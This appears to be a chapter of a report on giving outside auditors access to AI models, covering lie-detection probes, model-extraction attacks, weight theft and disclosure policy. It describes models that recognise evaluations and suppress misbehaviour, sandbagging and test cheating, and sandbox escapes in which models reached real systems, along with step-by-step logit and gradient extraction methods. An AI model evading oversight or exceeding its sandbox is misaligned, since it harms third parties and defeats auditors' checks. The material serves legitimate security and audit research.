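In their experiments, the researchers replace the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and gives a verdict. They train it on cases with known answers and test it on new ones. They vary the auditor's access from the model's answer alone, through logits or log-probabilities, to the activations of the last hidden layer and then of layers closer to the input. They also vary the number of queries, which they call data, and the number of parameters in the probe, which stands for computing power. They draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well. If one curve connects a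 combination with deep access and few queries to one with shallow access and many, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries.

They applied the method to three tasks.

**Fairness gap.** The probe estimates how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with gaps of various sizes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers at a time. Access to the models' internals added little because the gap depends only on a model's outputs, and an auditor mainly needs more of them. For a model that approves about half the time, the sampling error in the gap is about 0.32 with five people from each group and 0.10 with fifty.

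**Manipulated answers.** A dishonest developer might respond to an auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input. The researchers simulated this on 1,500 small classifiers, substituting a similar input that the model answered the opposite way with similar confidence. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, because an answer alone doesn't reveal which input produced it. The activations do carry traces of the input, especially in the first hidden layer.

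**Lies.** The study used four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the system prompt instructed the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

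Goyal and colleagues scored the fairness probe by its average error. For the others they used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie or manipulated answer gets a higher suspicion score from the probe than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (error) | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
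| Manipulated answers (AUROC) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rises up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely changes |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with the last hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by 0.035 at most, with 3,000 transcripts |

An auditor checking for a fairness gap can therefore accept shallow access in return for more queries. This trade usually works poorly for lie detection. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe averaged 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 it reached with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. For Mistral's model, though, extra data could make up for the missing layers. Scores from text alone also varied by model, from 0.78 for Mistral's to 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so a regulator that bases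 access rules on one model could get them wrong for another.

The most useful finding for a developer worried about leaks may be that, on most of these models, the lie detector worked nearly as well with one layer of activations as with full activations. The manipulation task needed deeper access, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

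The lie detector performed much worse on kinds of lie it had not seen in training. With the most data and access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model gives a different answer under pressure from the one it gives in neutral conditions. On these lies, the detector did no better than guessing for two of the models, and deeper access made it worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned details specific to its training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for deception in practice would not know in advance which kind of lie to train it on.

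The results have other limits. The classifiers in two of the tasks took only five input features and were too simple to need the protection of a security policy. The lie detection study used real language models, but on benchmark examples. The contour plots show the best of 64 training runs as judged on the test data, and a real auditor would not have the answers needed to make that choice. Other audit methods might do better with the same resources. Most importantly for the argument of Casper and colleagues, the access scale stops at activations. It leaves out gradients, fine-tuning and training data, including the kinds of access that helped auditors most in the earlier games.

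### Models that recognise tests

Black-box auditors assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption is becoming less reliable. In March 2025, the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and other leading models, and concluded that Sonnet 3.7 "often" recognises when it is in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points to growing evidence that capable models can recognise such tests and suppress bad behaviour during them.

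If a model can recognise tests, an audit can miss misbehaviour that it would otherwise almost certainly find. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real conversation out of a hundred, and an auditor runs 500 test conversations. If the model can't tell tests from real use, the chance that the auditor sees nothing wrong is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, only the other 50 can reveal the problem, and the chance of a clean result rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The auditor would write the same report in either case, but in the second it would be very weak evidence of good behaviour. Running more tests would help only to the extent that the model mistook them for real use.

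*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes that auditors look for signs inside a model that it recognises when it is being tested. They would train a probe on the activations involved in the model's decisions to distinguish tests from ordinary use. If the probe consistently does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, even if nobody has caught it doing so. This is a good reason for deeper access, but the probe might be picking up a difference in topic or style between the two sets of conversations, and a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Auditors would also need examples of ordinary use, which the developer holds.

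Fine-tuning is another way around the problem, at least for hidden abilities. In the sandbagging game, the auditors restored Cedar's performance by training it on a correct answer, without having to make the test seem real.

### What access cannot supply

Auditors need time to use deeper access. The auditors of Oak had permission to run the test that would probably have exposed it, but they ran out of time. Outside investigators sometimes have even less time. The three researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days.

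Skilled auditors are also scarce. Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), write that human auditors vary in ability and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. AI agents are easier to obtain, but they often make poor use of their access. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent never used the basic version of the text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. In another case, the agent was investigating a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder correctly highlighted features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

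Better tools for reading a model's internals would help, but they may be slow to arrive. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent try to improve their best method. The agent tried 78 variants over about 25 hours, including sparse autoencoders and attention weights, but found no new source of information inside the model. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points, mostly within the margin of error.

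## What auditor access can expose

The access that helps an auditor find flaws could also let the auditor, or an intruder using the auditor's account, copy the model, alter it or learn how the developer built it.

### Stolen weights

The weights are usually the most valuable thing a developer has to lose. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that they combine everything that went into training, including computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, so for the price of training GPT-4, a thief with its weights could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the structure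 of the weights. Once the thief had the model running, the developer could not monitor or restrict its use.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so the developer has a better chance of noticing someone copying them out. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. RAND also points out that most people who work with weights never need to read the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying.

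RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff from AI companies and government specialists in national security, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Most are ordinary methods that attackers have already used elsewhere, such as tricking staff into revealing passwords. Several would work against an auditor. A thief could bribe an auditor, get a job at the auditing firm, or look for an extra copy of the weights on a less secure machine. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. A developer may have good defences against these attacks while its auditor has none.

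The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger. RAND's list includes vendors with access to information, as well as access that the organisation has approved. The experts disagreed about rarer methods, such as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces like electromagnetic emissions. Most agreed only that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

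RAND also defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which should disrupt attacks by crime syndicates and insiders but not by nation-states. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It aims for security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

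An auditor that holds its own copy of the weights needs the same level of protection as the developer, because a state that cannot break into the developer will try the auditor next. Few auditing firms could afford level 4 or 5 protection on their own.

### Why gradients give more away than answers

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, an attacker could gradually work them out from the model's outputs. This is called model extraction, and some kinds of output reveal far more than others.

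Take a lender that scores applicants with a linear model:

f(x) = w·x + b

The model multiplies each of 1,000 facts about the applicant by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, b. An outsider who sees only the scores has 1,001 unknown numbers to find. Entering zero for every fact gives b. Entering 1 for the first fact and zero for the rest gives the first weight plus b, and so on. This takes 1,001 queries, which is the minimum because each score gives only one equation.

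The gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is w, so a single gradient reveals all 1,000 weights. One ordinary score then gives b, since b = f(x) − w·x.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, start from a version of this example without the constant and extend the result to a small neural network:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each of the network's h hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on only if the sum is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. When a change in the input switches one unit, the gradient gains or loses exactly that unit's contribution, wᵢAᵢ.

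The attacker uses this to recover the units one at a time. It draws a random line through the space of possible inputs, finds a stretch where the gradient changes, and keeps halving the stretch until it contains only one change. Subtracting the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other gives that unit's weights. After doing this for every unit, the attacker determines the signs with another 2h queries.

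The number of queries grows in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. An attacker who sees only outputs needs a number that grows with h times the number of inputs. With 100 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, the output-only attacker needs about 100,000 queries, compared with several hundred otherwise, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires the units' weight lists to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

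Milli and colleagues were worried about companies that explain their models' decisions to customers, since many of these explanations reveal the models' gradients. They also tried a cruder method on image classifiers, training a new model to match the gradients the attacker has seen. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, reports that the copy of one digit-recognition model reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only labels. For two larger image models, gradients cut the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten, although the accuracy target was lower.

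None of this shows that an auditor could copy a modern language model from its gradients. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why the exact methods fail on such models. Language models take words as input, so an attacker cannot change an input very slightly and measure the effect on the output. They also contain components the methods cannot handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers had extracted this way.

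An auditor with full white-box access can read the weights directly and doesn't need to extract them. The mathematics of extraction matters when a developer supplies gradients or activations but withholds the weights. The developer then has to consider how much an auditor could learn from thousands of queries combined, even if each one looks harmless.

### What logits reveal about the last layer

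Carlini and colleagues extracted some weights from commercial language models through the ordinary customer interface. Their attack is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how a seemingly minor feature can leak weights.

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final list of activations, h, by a table of weights, W, to get the logits:

z = Wh

W has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so z may contain 100,000 numbers while h contains only a few thousand. Every list of logits the model can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of W.

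A tiny model shows what this gives away. If the vocabulary has five tokens and h has two numbers, three prompts might produce these logits:

- (1, 1, 3, 0, 5)
- (2, 1, 5, 1, 8)
- (3, 1, 7, 2, 11)

The last list is twice the middle one minus the first. Any further list will also be a combination of the first two, so an outsider can tell that h has two numbers.

For a real model, the attacker collects more lists than h has numbers, then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to count how many are independent. The count stops rising when it reaches the length of h, known as the hidden size. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the count was 2,047.

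The same calculation recovers W, up to a linear change. The attacker gets WG, where G is an unknown square table of numbers. Because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh, WG and G⁻¹h produce the same logits as W and h, so the attacker cannot tell from the outputs which version the developer uses.

The team knew of no commercial interface that supplied complete logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The attackers used this feature to push four tokens at a time into the top five, beside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bias and moved on to the next four. Finding a hidden size of 2,048 takes a little over 2,048 prompts, with a little over 2,048 logits for each. At four logits per query, that is about a million queries.

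| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission in advance. It confirmed the sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the others, and deleted the data afterwards. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too. Both companies then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, as one defence, stopping customers from using log-probabilities and logit bias in the same query, since having both made the attack ten times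 cheaper.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next one. A competitor would mostly learn the model's width, which is a clue to its total size. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) has since studied the theory of such attacks using simpler models such as hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model.

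But an auditor may receive exactly what the two companies took away from customers. In the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, AL2 access includes log-probabilities and AL3 includes full logits. With full logits, slightly more than 2,048 prompts would replace a million queries.

A developer could add random noise to the numbers. Carlini and colleagues warn that noise makes a model less useful, but some audits could tolerate a lot of it. If a trigger makes a flaw a thousand times more likely, the auditor is looking for a difference of 6.9 in the log-probability, which noise of 0.1 would hardly obscure. The team reports only preliminary experiments on whether noise of that size would stop an extraction attack.

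### Copying abilities through answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model can do without learning any of its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Hurel and colleagues count this as a form of model theft. Their example is OpenAI's statement in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models. OpenAI complained about the misuse of an interface that any customer could use, and did not claim that anyone had broken in.

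An auditor's ordinary answers add little to the risk of distillation, because a competitor can buy similar ones. Some other kinds of auditor access are more useful for distillation. A text answer shows only which token the software drew at each step, whereas logits show the model's scores for all the alternatives. If a token has a probability of 1.6%, a customer would need about a thousand samples to estimate it to within about 0.4 percentage points, while an auditor with access to log-probabilities can read it from one query.

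Auditors may also get a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or one that the developer has not yet released. Transcripts from such a version contain answers that no customer could obtain, and they may remain on the auditor's computers long after the audit ends. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extraction attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation already does. For an auditor with only black-box access, distillation looks like the more realistic danger, though it would take far more questions than most audits require.

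### Leaking know-how

Outside-the-box access also exposes how a developer makes its models, which the developer may want to keep secret. RAND extended its work to these secrets in a second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with 20 experts and identifies 44 ways a developer's techniques could leak.

Techniques are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable can also be explained in a few words. Participants in the study's workshop said that the attention mechanism, the idea behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The experts rated human intelligence threats, such as spies who cultivate employees, as highly feasible even for the least capable class of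 attacker.

Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. Techniques also go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a two-year-old training method needs about eight times as much computing power as a current one to reach the same performance. A developer's reason for hiding a technique from an auditor therefore usually weakens with time.

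Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have the complete picture. This conflicts with auditing more directly than anything RAND recommends for weights. To judge whether a training process was sound, an auditor may need to talk to several teams and fit their accounts together, and might finish with a broader view than most employees have. The auditor would still remember what they learned after deleting the files at the end of the job.

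### Tampering and leaks: the Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to bring these dangers together in a single table, the Access–Risk Matrix, which they published in May 2026. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts. The rows of the matrix are kinds of access an auditor might have, and the columns are mostly ways in which that access could go wrong:

- Theft means that someone obtains a working copy of the model, including by distillation.
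- Reconstruction means that someone learns enough about the process to build a similar model.
- Manipulation means that someone alters the model itself.
- Bypass means that someone gets around its safeguards.
- Weaponisation is the use of the model to cause real harm. Hurel and colleagues treat this as an outcome of the other risks.
- Exposure is an accidental leak.
- Credentials covers stolen passwords and access keys.
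- Persistence means that access continues after the audit should have ended.

High means this kind of access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps substantially, and Low means it helps only indirectly. A dash means Hurel and colleagues marked the combination as not applicable.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
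|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
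| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Write access, which is permission to change the model's internals, gets more High ratings than any other kind of access. Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind because it lets an attacker tamper with the model's behaviour directly. A change to the weights persists and affects everyone who later uses the model, whereas a jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around the model's safety training, leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only for the session. An intruder with an auditor's write access could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor without poisoning any training data.

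This is inconvenient for auditors, because fine-tuning is a form of write access and was the most useful tool in the sandbagging game. But the danger depends on which copy the auditor changes. If the auditor fine-tunes a separate copy and cannot deploy it, customers will not be affected. The main remaining worry is that the altered copy will leak, perhaps with its safeguards removed. A developer that refuses all fine-tuning because of the High ratings would give up a valuable test to prevent something it could prevent with narrower restrictions.

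The High rating for bypass under questions and answers reflects the auditor's results more than the access itself, since any customer can try to get around a model's safeguards. The results may be a tested list of methods that work, with explanations of why, which would be very useful to an attacker until the developer has fixed the problems. This is why Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as High for test results, even though they place this kind of access among the least risky overall.

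Training data also gets a High rating for both accidental exposure and reconstruction. Records of how a developer chose, cleaned and ordered its data are close to a recipe. The data may also contain personal information. Hurel and colleagues note that researchers have reconstructed part of the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without being given it.

The last two columns describe ordinary computer security problems, which can make all the others worse. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The tokens let the attackers take large amounts of customer data from those accounts. An auditor is in much the same position as Drift, which was a trusted outsider with standing access.

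**The ratings are expert judgements, and they don't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do.** Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative rather than conclusive" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Readers also can't rank the rows by adding up the ratings. Hurel and colleagues say that questions and answers and test results carry the lowest overall risk, yet configuration is the only row without a High rating.

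Google, which supported the project, is one of the developers that would have to open their models to auditors, and staff from leading AI companies took part in the workshops. Developers have a commercial interest in making outside access look dangerous, but the conclusions show no obvious sign of this. Evaluators also took part, and the paper argues for wider access with protections that match the risk, not for blanket restrictions.

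### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA, then a leading language model. The full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. That may describe Meta's role, but someone uploaded the files, and we can't infer that person's intentions from Meta's.

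Of the examples Hurel and colleagues give, LLaMA is the closest to a leak from an audit. The researchers who received the model were not auditors hired to check Meta's claims, but Hurel and colleagues describe the researchers' work as partly about safety and security. Meta had vetted the recipients but hadn't restricted what they could do with the files. A developer can sue whoever puts a model on a public network but cannot get the model back, and RAND calls the LLaMA leak irreversible. RAND also cites press reports of a possible second case involving the French company Mistral.

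*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a more recent case in which a model was accessed but not copied. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access the company had given to an outside contractor. Temporary use is far less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer can end the access once it notices. The case still shows that a developer's ability to restrict access depends on the security of the outsiders it lets in.

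### Tests that reached real companies

Audits can also harm people who have no part in them. Evaluators test whether a model could help a hacker by letting it attack imitation computer systems in an environment that is meant to be isolated, but in 2026 some of these environments turned out not to be.

An opinion column in SC Media, a computer security trade publication, summarises the companies' disclosures. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems from an outside party's test environment. At least two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In one run, the model solved its exercise by publishing a malicious software package in a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it.

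OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test run by Irregular, the company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on model weights. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did. Its target's fictional name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site while treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later said that all of its customers' disclosures traced to one fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and told those affected.

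The rate of three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, understates the danger of the faulty set-up because the total includes runs that never used it. The incidents also show that an evaluator who knows a lot about security can still make a basic configuration mistake.

They differed from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's own isolated tests by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Keeping tests in-house would have made Irregular's mistake harmless, but it did not prevent that escape.

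The Irregular cases do not fit well anywhere in the Access–Risk Matrix. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks, unintended security failures and misbehaviour by the model, but they concentrate on the first two. In the Irregular cases, a human error gave the model a way out, and the model then did the damage. Nobody stole anything from the developer, and the victims were third parties who had not agreed to take part.

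The columnist suggests that evaluators keep a dated record of the exact set-up for every run. If a fault were discovered months later, they could then tell each customer whether it had affected that customer's tests.

### What an auditor adds to the risk

A developer's secrets are never completely safe, so an auditor's access should be judged by the risk it adds. Some kinds of access add almost none. For example, an auditor may only need to query a released model, and millions of customers can already do that, try to get around its safeguards and save its answers for distillation.

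The companies that run a developer's servers may be able to learn much more. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes attacks through services and equipment that the developer uses. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. Employees are in an even better position to learn a developer's secrets. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets about the computing centres where the company trains its models.

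How much a few extra people matter depends on how many already have access. Imagine that 500 employees can reach the weights and that each has one chance in 10,000 of leaking them in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Five auditors who are as reliable as employees would raise the chance by about 0.05 percentage points. If each auditor were 20 times as risky as an employee, perhaps because of poorly protected laptops, the chance would rise to 5.8%.

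If the developer cut the number of employees with access to 20, the chance of a leak without auditors would fall to 0.2%, and the same five risky auditors would raise it to 1.2%. The auditors add about one percentage point of risk in either case, but with fewer employees who have access, they make a leak six times as likely. A developer with hundreds of people who can reach its weights therefore has a weak case for turning away five auditors on security grounds. A developer with very strict controls has a better case, unless the auditors work under the same controls.

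The comparison leaves out how an audit might improve security. An auditor who finds that 480 of those 500 employees do not need access, and persuades the developer to revoke it, would reduce the risk by far more than the audit added.

None of the suspected thefts from AI developers that Hurel and colleagues cite involved an evaluator. The suspects were a competitor using a customer interface and a former employee. The LLaMA case comes closest to an exception, but they do not identify who uploaded the model.

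This is only weak evidence that auditors are safe. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents. RAND adds that the most advanced attackers usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most auditors also could not have taken a closed model's weights even if they had wanted to, since no white-box test of such a model was publicly known by early 2026.

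## Whether keeping a model secret makes it secure

Computer security specialists have argued for decades against relying on secrecy about how a system works, and most now think it a mistake. This is a reason to doubt that the safest model is one outsiders know nothing about, even if every outsider with access adds some risk. But the specialists' reasons apply to some parts of an AI system much better than to others.

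### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The best known is that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The army then needs to protect only the key, a short piece of information that determines how the system scrambles a message.

Suppose an army shifts every letter of its messages three places along the alphabet and relies on the enemy not knowing this. Once a captured clerk explains the method, the enemy can read every message. Changing the shift will not help for long, because there are only 25 to try. A modern cipher has a public design and a secret key of, say, 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Testing them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. If a key leaks, its owner can pick another in less than a second, and the old key will not decrypt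 later messages.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They concede that hiding a design can help, since attackers first have to figure out how the system works. But a developer that depends on secrecy may feel safer than it is, and it loses the help of people who would have found its mistakes.

### Why computer security came to favour scrutiny

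Nobody knows how to build a large program without flaws, so companies depend on people finding them. Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Many companies now pay outsiders who report flaws, but Hall and colleagues recall that companies once often sued these outsiders or attacked their reputations, and think AI is at a similar early stage. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some developers have asked researchers to remove parts of their findings.

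Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, while coordinated disclosure means warning the developer privately and publishing after a delay. Crypto-Gram (2001), a security newsletter, compares such policies by graphing danger against time. The area under the curve is the "window of exposure", and a good policy makes it as small as possible.

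Suppose a few criminals already know about a flaw and use it five times a day. If nobody publishes it, the developer feels little pressure and takes 200 days to fix it, which allows 1,000 attacks. If the finder publishes it immediately, attacks rise to 100 a day, but the developer fixes it in a week. That allows 700 attacks before the fix and perhaps 300 more on people who are slow to install it, for the same total of 1,000. If the finder instead gives the developer 30 days' private warning, there are 150 attacks before the fix and the same 300 afterwards, for a total of 450.

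The result depends on how quickly the developer can repair the flaw. If a repair takes 200 days whatever anyone does, immediate publication leads to 20,000 attacks, compared with 1,000 under secrecy.

Openness about attacks can also show that some things should stay private. AOL and Netflix released user data they believed was anonymous, and others then identified some of the users. Hall and colleagues describe how organisations became more reluctant to publish such data, while researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to measure how much published statistics reveal about individuals.

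Not everyone accepts Kerckhoffs's principle. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) points out that the principle lets attackers study a defence freely while the defender knows little about them, which seems to favour the attackers. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* argues that, under reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. If so, neither openness nor secrecy is better in general, and the better choice in each case depends on what gives one side an advantage.

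### Why weights make a poor key

One way to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to AI is to treat the architecture and training method as the design and the weights as the key. The developer would then publish the design and protect the weights. But weights differ from a cryptographic key in ways that weaken the comparison.

A one-terabyte file of model weights is more than 60 billion times as large as a 128-bit cryptographic key, which makes its theft easier to notice. But if someone does steal the weights, the developer can't do the equivalent of changing a key. The weights are valuable in themselves, not just as a way to open something else, so the stolen model would go on working even if the developer spent tens of millions of dollars training a new one.

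Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the defences around a model's weights, so a developer can keep the weights themselves secret without making the mistake he warned about. The developer should assume that a thief knows which servers hold the weights, how the encryption works and which jobs give access to them, and should build defences that work anyway.

Flaws are also harder to repair in a model than in ordinary software. An engineer can often fix a program by correcting a few lines, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. The developer can train the model further, which may change other behaviour, or put a filter around it, which leaves the flaw in place. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often add a filter quickly, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

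Hall and colleagues also point out that security engineers can usually publish a system's design without exposing the private data it handles. But a language model's training data shape its weights, so a developer that publishes the weights may also expose other people's information.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Computer specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, tried to explain in a 2004 article when each side is right. As the Cybersecurity Wiki's page on *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* explains, he sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

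| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army gains nothing by publishing a map of its minefield. But the maker of an encryption program may gain a lot by publishing its code, because outside experts may notice mistakes while attackers learn little they could not find out for themselves. A warning about an unfixed flaw helps both attackers and defenders, so the finder has a reason to share it only with people who can help fix it.

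Whether secrecy protects a system depends largely on how often attackers can try to break in. Swire (2001), in the draft paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but later ones will hear about it and walk around it. A hidden camera stays useful for longer, because trespassers can pass it many times without discovering it. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption are more like the pit, since hackers can easily attack them again and again.

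How much attackers learn from each try also matters. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever the next digit is right, a thief needs at most 40 tries. A safety filter that openly refuses a request gives a similar clue, because the attacker can change a few words and see whether it still refuses.

A developer that runs its own model can try to limit these attempts by capping the number of questions and closing suspicious accounts. Aitel (2004) argued on a security mailing list that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary, and Swire replied that this is not always possible if the program runs on somebody else's system. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and says that new accounts replaced banned ones. A developer should therefore expect attackers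 to test its filters many times. It has a better reason to hide how a system silently flags suspicious accounts, since such a system works more like the camera.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) identifies a flaw in safeguards that leading developers had never described in detail. This suggests that developers should expect adaptive attackers to defeat a safeguard that relies mainly on secrecy.

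Swire concludes that disclosure is most useful to defenders when many third parties use a system and nobody can contact only the friendly ones or order everyone to install a fix. These conditions apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. If a researcher finds a flaw in such a model, a public warning may be the only way to reach everyone who runs it. A developer with the only copy can often fix a problem before telling the public.

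### Whether AI research is different

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the larger versions of GPT-2, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released the model in stages. Critics responded with arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, wrote that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile.

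Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think that these critics borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held. In their framework, a publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. The same is true for defenders, but they also need an effective defence that people can adopt without too much expense or effort.

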